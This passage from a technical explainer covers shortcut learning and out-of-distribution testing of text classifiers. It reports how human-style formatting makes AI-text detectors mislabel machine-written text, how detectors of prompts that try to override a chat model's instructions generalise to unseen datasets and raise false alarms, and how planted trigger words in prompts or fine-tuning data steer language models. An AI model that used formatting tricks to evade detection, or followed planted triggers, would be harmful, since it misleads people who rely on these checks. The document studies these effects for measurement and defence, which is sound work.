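net flip rate = share of correct decisions reversed by human formatting − share reversed by machine formatting

net score drop = mean fall in the machine score with human formatting − mean fall with machine formatting

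The machine score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for texts the detector rates as more likely to be machine-written. The flip rate covers only the machine-written texts that the detector originally labelled correctly, while the score drop covers all 500. Positive values mean that human formatting shifted the detector's output further towards "human" than the placebo did.

The table shows results for a public RoBERTa detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT texts. The detector was not trained on any of the ten collections.

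| Collection | Machine texts caught | Net flip rate | Net score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv abstracts | 31.8% | 45.3% | 0.200 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 36.6% | 57.9% | 0.267 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv abstracts | 44.4% | 42.3% | 0.207 |
| IDMGSP, introductions to papers | 47.8% | −33.9% | −0.171 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 63.2% | −1.6% | −0.010 |

On the arXiv abstracts, human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct decisions, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The mean score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. (Voznyuk and Grabovoy's abstract gives 20% to 27% as the share of correct decisions reversed, but their results table shows that range as the fall in score.)

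The flip rates come from a minority of the texts, since the detector caught only 32% to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts. On M4, it caught 183 of 500, and the net effect was about 106 reversals. The abstracts it caught may have been those with the most machine-like formatting, which would make the flip rate unusually high. Measuring the score drop avoids this selection, though a score that is already low can't fall much further.

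The IDMGSP collection is a useful control because its formatting cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. If the detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, machine formatting should cause more errors than human formatting. It did, reversing 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for human formatting. The selection of texts should inflate a positive effect, so it can't easily explain a negative one. The mean score over all 500 texts also changed direction. In CHEAT, where the two classes have almost the same formatting, the net effect was close to zero.

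The detector used line breaks as evidence of a human writer, but did not use their absence as evidence of a machine. When the researchers gave machine formatting to human texts that the detector had labelled correctly, its label changed for no more than 2% of them.

Other detectors relied less on formatting. OpenAI's older detector for GPT-2 text had an average net score drop of 0.132 on the arXiv abstracts. RADAR, which was trained against a program that paraphrases texts to avoid detection, had an average drop of −0.004.

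Formatting can also affect a detector indirectly, through the software that prepares the text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a Russian text that several detection models had confidently labelled as machine-written. Removing the emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but changed where the software separated the heading from the prose. Every model that this change could affect then labelled the text as human-written.

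Many cues can't be edited out so cleanly. In CHEAT and another collection of abstracts, the main surface difference between human and machine writing was average word length, which can't be changed without changing the words. An investigator testing a word cue can still run a control by making equally large edits elsewhere and leaving the cue in place. If those edits lower the probability as much as removing the cue does, the drop after removing the cue is not evidence that the classifier relies on it.

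## How is performance on data from other sources measured?

An investigator measures how well a classifier handles data from other sources by testing it on labelled texts from those sources. These texts differ from the training data in many properties at once, whereas an edit changes one property of a text. The result depends on how the sources differ from the training data and on what the investigator compares the score with.

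### Three kinds of shift

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls each source of text an environment, with its own joint distribution of texts and labels. For sentiment analysis, formal book reviews could be one environment and informal tweets another. The aim is a classifier f whose loss is as low as possible in its worst environment:

min over f of ( max over e of R^e(f) )

where R^e(f) is the average loss of f on texts from environment e. Nobody can test every possible environment, so in practice the maximum covers only the datasets that someone has collected and labelled.

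Environments can differ in at least three ways:

| What changes | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Topics or style | "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." | "battery dead after 2 days lol" |
| Proportions of groups | 2% of comments mention a religion | 20% of comments mention a religion |
| Meaning of the label | "Decent, nothing special" is neutral | there is no neutral label, and the same text is negative |

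Real datasets often differ in all three, but each cause requires a different response. If only the proportions change, the classifier's accuracy within each group stays the same, so its overall accuracy can be recalculated from the new proportions. If the meaning of the label changes, even a classifier that learned the old meaning perfectly will misclassify some of the new examples.

### A separate test dataset

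The simplest design is to train on one dataset and test on another for the same task. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) show how much the results depend on the choice of test dataset. They trained T5-large, a network that outputs its answers as text, on Amazon product reviews and tested it on seven sentiment datasets. To measure how similar each dataset was to the Amazon reviews, they used another network to turn every text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists within each dataset, and compared the averages on a scale where 100 means identical.

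| Test dataset | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to be hard for models | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | single sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

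The classifier lost no accuracy on IMDB but almost half its accuracy on SemEval, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which dataset they tested. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since IMDB and DSC contain no neutral texts and are therefore easier than the other datasets. Similarity to the Amazon reviews also predicted the score poorly. DynaSent is more similar to them than IMDB is, yet the classifier scored lower on it.

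Many earlier studies trained on IMDB and tested on SST, or the other way round. Yuan and colleagues consider this a weak test because both datasets contain film reviews, with a similarity of 84.6. For their own benchmark, they took at most one dataset from each type of source and favoured those on which the score fell most. This makes the test demanding, but the average drop on these datasets will overstate the drop on a typical new source.

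### A matrix of training and test datasets

With several datasets, an investigator can train one classifier on each and test every classifier on all of them. The results form a matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores.

Comparing an off-diagonal score with the diagonal score in its row shows how much the classifier's performance dropped on new data. Comparing it with the diagonal score in its column shows how far the classifier falls short of one trained for that data, which accounts for some test sets being harder than others.

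*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports results for which the two comparisons lead to different conclusions. It tested classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human-written text on two collections, PAN CLEF and COLING. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 score of 96.9 out of 100 on that collection but only 67.2 on COLING. Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78.1 and 82.8 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on COLING. Comparing each classifier's scores on the two collections (the rows) suggests that only those trained on PAN CLEF transferred badly.

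Comparing scores on the same test set suggests that the loss from training on the other dataset was similar in both directions, and that much of the apparent asymmetry arose because COLING is harder. On COLING, classifiers trained on COLING scored only about 80, which is about 13 points above the 67.2 for those trained on PAN CLEF. On PAN CLEF, classifiers trained on PAN CLEF scored over 95, at least 12 points above those trained on COLING.

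### Do classifiers learn arguments or datasets?

Argument mining is the task of finding arguments in text. In its basic form, a classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument or part of one. For example, "Students should study, because it improves grades" contains an argument, and the words "should" and "because" would signal an argument on any topic.

Feger, Boland and Dietze (*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, 2025) tested whether classifiers learn this kind of structure or the subject matter of a particular dataset. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17. They drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each, using 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and WRAP, a network with extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic.

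This gave a 17 × 17 matrix of macro-F1 scores for each network. Using the best network's score in each cell, the diagonal averaged 0.79. Off the diagonal, 97% of the scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, about the level of random guessing. In one exception, BERT trained on SciARK, which consists of sentences from scientific papers, scored 0.82 on the medical abstracts of AbstRCT, not far below the 0.89 of the best network trained on AbstRCT itself.

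Feger and colleagues then trained the networks on 16 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 17 (a leave-one-dataset-out design). The four networks averaged between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 over the whole matrix. More varied training data may have helped, but each training set was also 16 times as large, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

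A further experiment removed function words, connectives and punctuation, about half of the words. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". If the networks depended on words like "should" and "because", their scores should have dropped sharply. The table gives the best score from the four networks for six of the datasets.

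| Dataset | Source of the sentences | Trained on it | Trained on the other 16 | Trained on it, function words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstRCT | medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ArguminSci | computer graphics papers | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| TACO | tweets | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| IAM | various websites | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| FinArg | company earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
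| AEC | online debates | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On AbstRCT, the score using only the remaining words was almost the same as with the full sentences. Across the whole matrix, removing the function words lowered the average scores of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT by at most 0.02, and WRAP's by 0.05. Feger and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on content words, which differ greatly between datasets. Any two datasets share only 7% to 36% of their combined vocabulary, but more than 73% of their function and connecting words.

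However, relying on content words isn't always a mistake. The words "increase" and "easily" still suggest a proposal and its benefit, and some arguments contain no connectives.

### When datasets define the label differently

The AEC result has a simpler explanation. AEC's creators labelled sentences as arguments by looking for five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A network trained on AEC can score 0.96 by finding these markers, but nothing in the other datasets would train a network to treat them as decisive.

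The definition of an argument also varies among the remaining datasets. Eleven of the 17 label claims, but their creators variously understood a claim as a conclusion, a stance or any argumentative statement. In another dataset, UKP, an argument must include evidence or reasoning for or against a topic. A bare statement such as "Nuclear power is too dangerous" could therefore count as an argument in one dataset but not in another.

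Some of the errors off the diagonal are therefore correct by the training dataset's definition. Averaged over all the experiments, the networks recognised about 56% of the arguments and 74% of the other sentences. Feger and colleagues see this imbalance as a further sign that the definitions differ. To find out how much of a drop comes from the definition, an investigator can relabel a sample of the new texts using the training dataset's guidelines. Predictions that no longer count as errors after relabelling were correct by the definition the classifier was trained on.

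The scores may also be slightly higher than a user without labelled data would get, because Feger and colleagues chose the training settings using a separate part of each target dataset.

### Which data to leave out

A test is harder when the held-out data differ more from the training data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compared three ways of testing a detector of machine-written text. Performance fell most when the detector was trained on one benchmark and tested on another. It fell less when the researchers held out one subject area of a single benchmark, because the remaining areas came from the same project. When they trained the detector on several benchmarks and held out another, it still did far worse on the new benchmark than on data from its training sources.

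The detector's confidence could not be used to identify its errors. It assigned a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% to 99.4% of 10,000 texts from the left-out subject areas.

### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

Companies that offer chat models often use a classifier to block malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or text that tries to override the model's instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a weighted sum, like the simple film-review classifier, but instead of word counts it used 4,096 numbers that the language model Llama 3.1 8B computes while processing a prompt.

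Fomin measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a malicious prompt with a harmless one, and the malicious prompt scores higher in all but the pair with 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

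In ordinary cross-validation, an investigator divides all the examples at random into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this so that each part is tested once. The AUC was 0.996 with this method and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets for the leave-one-dataset-out test, leaving 17. For classifiers built on three other language models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

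Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Trained on other examples from it | Trained only on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

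The drop in performance on one dataset is a poor predictor of the drop on another, and it also depends on the language model the classifier is built on. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the malicious prompts in the InjecAgent dataset without training on it, while one built on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy if some datasets resemble each other. Fomin repeated the test, leaving out whole categories of prompt instead of single datasets. Accuracy on the two datasets of directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the classifier could no longer train on one of them and be tested on the other.

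### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, although the largest dataset contains only about 14% of the prompts. The classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

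The result shows that information about the source is available. This matters because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven datasets is enough to know the label. For example, a classifier could learn that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless, without learning what makes a prompt malicious.

To find features with this problem, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. The coefficient retention of feature j is

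r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets )

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, about 1.9 when any one of most datasets is left out, and 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05. Nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign, so the feature went from being evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse.

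Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. This 28% share depends on the choice of cut-off. It would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so comparing those rates alone would not have identified them as shortcuts. Most of the 14 depended on one-class datasets.

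Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. A feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. The 14 features also don't explain the drop in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they caused it. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, because other features made up for them.

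### The trouble with one-class datasets

One-class datasets also make the drop harder to interpret. AUC compares the scores of malicious and harmless prompts, so it can't be calculated for a dataset with only malicious prompts. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Each round has a different classifier, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. This mismatch could explain some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912.

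High accuracy on a one-class dataset is meaningful only alongside results on datasets of the opposite class, as with the hateful and non-hateful cases in HateCheck.

Fomin checked whether one-class datasets caused the whole gap by looking only at datasets with both classes. After excluding one that was 95% malicious, the average gap in accuracy on the other five was 12.5 points. One of those five is 91% malicious, but the table above also shows large drops on Jayavibhav and Qualifire, where the classes are much more balanced. One-class datasets make it easier for a classifier to learn the source instead of the task, but the problem also occurs on mixed datasets.

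### False alarms on harmless prompts

A combined score can hide a problem that affects only one class. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors of malicious prompts and tested them on ordinary test data and on two sets of harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects. They selected 872 of these harmless prompts by topic from three public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. The table shows the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a detector labels as malicious.

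| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | False positives, ordinary test data | False positives, public collections | False positives, written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Weighted words and word pairs | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

Incorrect gold labels can't explain rates this high. A second person checked 200 of the prompts labelled harmless, without seeing the labels, and agreed that 199 were harmless.

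Requiring a higher score before flagging a prompt didn't solve the problem either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but no detector kept an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary data with a false positive rate of 10% or less on the prompts from public collections. DeBERTa came closest, with an average false positive rate of 22.6%.

The share of harmless prompts a detector would block in use depends on how common such difficult prompts are. If 5% of harmless prompts resembled those from the public collections and the rest resembled the ordinary test data, DeBERTa would flag 0.05 × 31.4% + 0.95 × 1.2%, or about 2.7%. That is more than double its 1.2% rate on ordinary data, and most of the errors would affect people who write about security.

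Shire and Kim also added difficult harmless examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false positives on the prompts they had written themselves, but most of the false positives on the public prompts remained. If they had tested only on prompts made in the same way as the new training examples, the problem would have appeared solved.

### Accuracy by group

Breaking accuracy down by group doesn't require a second dataset. It tests how a classifier would cope if the groups in its own data became more or less common. Suppose the groups do not overlap, a_g is the accuracy in group g, and w_g is that group's share of the new data. Then

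aggregate accuracy = sum of w_g × a_g ≥ lowest a_g

because an average can't be lower than its smallest component. The worst-group accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum for any change in the proportions, as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same. It offers no such guarantee if the topics, the style or the meaning of the label change.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 replication, BERT scored 92.6% overall and 59.0% in the worst of the 16 Civil Comments groups in *WILDS*. This gap is close to the one in the original experiments, where DistilBERT scored 92.2% overall and 56.0% in the worst group, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022).

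Worst-group accuracy can be improved with only a small drop in overall accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer on balanced groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% while overall accuracy fell to 91.0%.

Worst-group accuracy alone can still fail to reveal a trade-off. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of BERT trained to discount different sets of cues. Their worst-group accuracies were 66.0% and 69.3%. For each of the eight identities, the first version was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Which version is better depends on whether wrongly flagging harmless comments is worse than missing toxic ones, so the accuracies of all 16 groups are more useful than the minimum.

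The minimum group accuracy is also biased downwards when groups are small. If the true accuracy is 80% in each of 16 groups of 100 examples, the standard error in each group is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will then be about 73% on average, which is 7 points below the true accuracy by chance alone.

### How to report a drop and its uncertainty

A drop in accuracy from 90% on the original source to 75% on a new one is easier to interpret if the report also gives two baselines for the new data. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the new source shows how hard the data are, and the accuracy of always choosing the most common label shows how much of the 75% can be reached without using the text.

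For two separate test sets with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In Fomin's results, accuracy on Deepset fell by 2.5 points, from 80.2% on 116 prompts to 77.7% on 546. The standard error of this drop is about 4.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, but the two sets were larger, with 2,060 and 8,236 prompts. The standard error is therefore only about 0.4 points, and the smaller drop is much better established.

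As with the HANS templates, treating every example as independent understates the uncertainty when the examples come from only a few sources. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the AUC on unseen datasets, 0.911 to 0.915, is too narrow for this reason. Accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets averaged 80.6% and ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. The standard error of that average is about 4 points if the datasets are treated as independent, but only about 0.1 points if the prompts are.

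Training runs that agree closely on ordinary test data can also differ considerably on data from other sources or on the worst-performing group. Shire and Kim trained each network five times. DeBERTa's false positive rate on the prompts from public collections had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, while its F1 on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of only 0.0008. In Ravuru and Srivastava's three BERT runs on Civil Comments, the standard deviations were 1.3 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.02 points for aggregate accuracy.

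A report should also state how the researchers chose between versions of a classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for improving performance on new sources is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. If researchers pick the version that does best on the new test data, they have used those data for development, and the score will be too high. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods under the same conditions on seven collections, carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods.

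### Does a better in-distribution score predict a better OOD score?

If classifiers that are more accurate on in-distribution data are also more accurate on new data, developers can choose between them using ordinary test data, even if all of them lose accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern in many image tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on in-distribution data against its accuracy on new data.

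The points lay close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled both accuracies with the probit function. This function converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under it to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, and 95% becomes 1.64. If a task's line puts every rescaled accuracy 0.6 lower on the new data, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data will fall to about 75%, and one with 95% will fall to about 85%.

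For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on a newly collected version. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. But the pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

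Yuan and colleagues found that, for sentiment analysis and most of their toxicity tests, models that scored better on the original data also scored better on the new data, although the gap between the two scores widened as scores improved. The pattern was different for natural language inference, where they trained networks on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to mislead a model. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose again. It stayed below 40% throughout, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

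A simple model, which extends the earlier example of the two directors, shows how the relationship can go either way. Suppose a classifier follows a cue in a share λ of texts and judges the others by their remaining content, with accuracy b. If q is again the share of texts in which the cue agrees with the gold label, the classifier's accuracy is

λq + (1 − λ)b

Let q be 95% in the original data and 50% in the new data.

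| Reliance on the cue (λ) | Accuracy without the cue (b) | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 87.5% | 65% |

The classifiers in the first three rows differ only in how much they rely on the cue, and those that score higher on the original data score lower on the new data. The classifiers in the second and fourth rows differ only in how well they use the rest of the text, and the one that scores higher on the original data also scores higher on the new data. Whether a study finds a positive or negative relationship between the two scores therefore depends partly on which models it includes.

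In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give evidence that earlier studies missed negative relationships for this reason. They took networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The negative relationship was no longer visible when they plotted only the models with ten passes and combined all the starting networks. They also found negative relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets and noticed the same pattern in published results for three NLI benchmarks.

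Errors in the gold labels can also reverse the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour was weakly correlated with the label, and made that correlation weaker in the new test data. When few training labels were wrong, models that did better on the original data also did better on the new data, but when many were wrong, models that did better on the original data did worse on the new data. In a separate experiment with satellite images, stopping training before the model had memorised the wrong labels restored the positive relationship.

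Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show a positive relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data because the cues in them don't become harmful in the new data. In the simple model, if q fell only from 95% to 92%, following the cue would still help on both datasets, so a benchmark meant to expose the shortcut would instead give higher scores to classifiers that used it.

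Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on an OOD benchmark overall but worse on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for groups of examples on which these models did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Searching enough possible groups will turn up some negative relationships by chance, but the researchers report that the examples in their groups also had related content. A developer who chooses a model by its average OOD score could therefore choose one that does worse on a large and recognisable part of the new data.

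## Do large language models used as classifiers follow shallow cues?

A user can turn a general language model into a classifier with a prompt that contains the possible labels, possibly a few labelled examples, and the text to classify. Because the model needs no training on the task, there may be no task training set in which to count words. An investigator can still look for correlations in three other places.

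| Where the cue correlates with the label | What the model's predictions can show |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | whether this prompt taught the cue, because the investigator can change the examples and ask again |
| Fine-tuning data, if any | whether fine-tuning taught the cue, by comparison with the same model before fine-tuning |
| Evaluation data | whether the model relies on the cue, but not where it learned to |

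The model was not trained on the evaluation data, so a correlation in that data affects its score but does not explain its behaviour. The explanation may lie in the model's general training data, which companies rarely publish. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tested whether models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. It could not confirm that either model was trained on the collection that contains the correlation.

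### Shortcuts in the prompt's examples

Suppose a prompt contains these four examples:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| We watched it on Tuesday and loved every minute. | positive |
| A warm, funny film, even on a wet Tuesday. | positive |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative |
| Two hours of dull speeches. | negative |

The user then asks for the label of "I saw it on Tuesday and nearly fell asleep." Sentiment and the word "Tuesday" each account for the labels of all four examples. If the model answers "positive", the investigator can move "Tuesday" to the two negative examples and ask again. If the answer changes to "negative", the prediction must depend on the examples.

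In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment with GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models. They used prompts with four examples and added a trigger to the examples with one label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut". They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. The table shows the results for SST-2 film reviews.

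| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with the word, in points | Drop with the sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Two controls support the explanation that the models had learned the trigger from the prompt. Adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. In a separate experiment with eight examples, a trigger in just one of them caused a large drop in accuracy.

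Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. The 13-billion-parameter model's results on film reviews fit this conclusion, but on product reviews the trigger sentence lowered its score by 34.6 points, less than the 49 to 59 points lost by the three smaller OPT models. All of these models are several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show how current models treat a planted word.

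The examples may also have little effect on a model's answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how to check this by comparing the answers a model gives with no examples, with correctly labelled examples and with examples whose labels have been swapped. If the answers hardly differ, correlations in the examples can't be having much effect.

### Cues learned in fine-tuning

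Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested subtler cues by planting them in fine-tuning data. They used three kinds of cue: occurrence (a word, or any word from a category), style (formality, or imitation of an author) and concept (what else the text discusses). For one occurrence cue, they added "honestly" to more of the business reviews at each higher star rating: none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. One test set had the same pattern and another had it reversed.

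The table shows how far macro-F1, on a 100-point scale, fell from the first test set to the second.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" in business reviews | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Naming a country or a city in business reviews | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway in texts labelled by emotion | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
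| Opinion of a beer's aroma, when rating how it feels in the mouth | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models mostly relied less on inserted words than BERT did, but all of them relied heavily on an author's style. Llama 2 13B scored highest of the four models on ordinary reviews with "honestly" (72.3) and lowest when the pattern was reversed (16.1). Zhou and colleagues mark the much smaller drops of the other two Llama models as statistically significant, but not this one, so its size is uncertain.

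Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows which cues the fine-tuning added. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. In the first task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the second, it classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, and the cue was the person's gender.

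In the fine-tuning data, one value of the cue appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed these proportions. The table gives the AUC averaged over the six models, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and cue | Fine-tuned? | AUC with the cue reversed | AUC with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, user's opinion | no | 0.113 | 0.619 |
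| Maths, user's opinion | yes | 0.077 | 0.662 |
| Occupation, gender | no | 0.762 | 0.785 |
| Occupation, gender | yes | 0.378 | 0.942 |

The models followed the user's opinion before any fine-tuning. Without the opinion, they graded the solutions only slightly better than chance, and when it was misleading, they ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Gender had little effect on the original models, so their strong reliance on it after fine-tuning came from the planted correlation.

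Matton and colleagues also derive how strongly a cue should affect a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Assume that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. A cue value s then shifts the log-odds of label 1 by

λ(s) = log( P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) )

If 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the data were men, λ would be log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for "man" and −2.94 for "woman". A biography whose other content was equally consistent with both occupations would get a 95% probability of "attorney" with a man's name and pronouns and 5% with a woman's. An investigator can measure the actual shift without gold labels by editing the cue and averaging the change in log-odds.

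### A patient's gender in clinical notes

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner reported a similar test on hospital discharge summaries in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 16 diseases was present, once with a word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender as male and once with a word that gave it as female, and kept the summary the same. They chose diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis.

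The answer changed in 25% of cases overall. The rate was 53.5% for hypertension (284 of 531 summaries), 35.1% for diabetes and 9.7% for gout. Rewording the prompt gave a similar overall rate of 21%.

These figures may overstate reliance on gender itself. Some answers may have changed because the prompt said the patient was male while the summary referred to the patient as "she". The comparison also lacks a control, such as swapping two equally irrelevant words, to show how often any small change to the prompt alters the answer. An answer about hypertension that changes half the time is still unreliable, whatever the cause.

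Cues that are not demographic can also affect the model's answer. In a task about drug use, removing mentions of alcohol and smoking from a patient's notes changed the answer in 31.7% of cases. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help on the disease task. It corrected 35.7% of the errors but turned 47.5% of the correct answers into errors, though the researchers also counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Their own method, which adjusts an answer according to how the model's preference changes from its early layers to its late ones, reduced the rate for hypertension to 38.0%.

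All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sakib and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Zack and colleagues on a larger model, GPT-4. In 37% of cases, changing the patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

BERT is a discriminative classifier, which estimates the probability of each label given the text, P(y | X). A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text is under each label and chooses the label with the highest P(X | y) × P(y). With a language model, this means putting "positive" before a review and computing the probability of the whole review, then doing the same with "negative".

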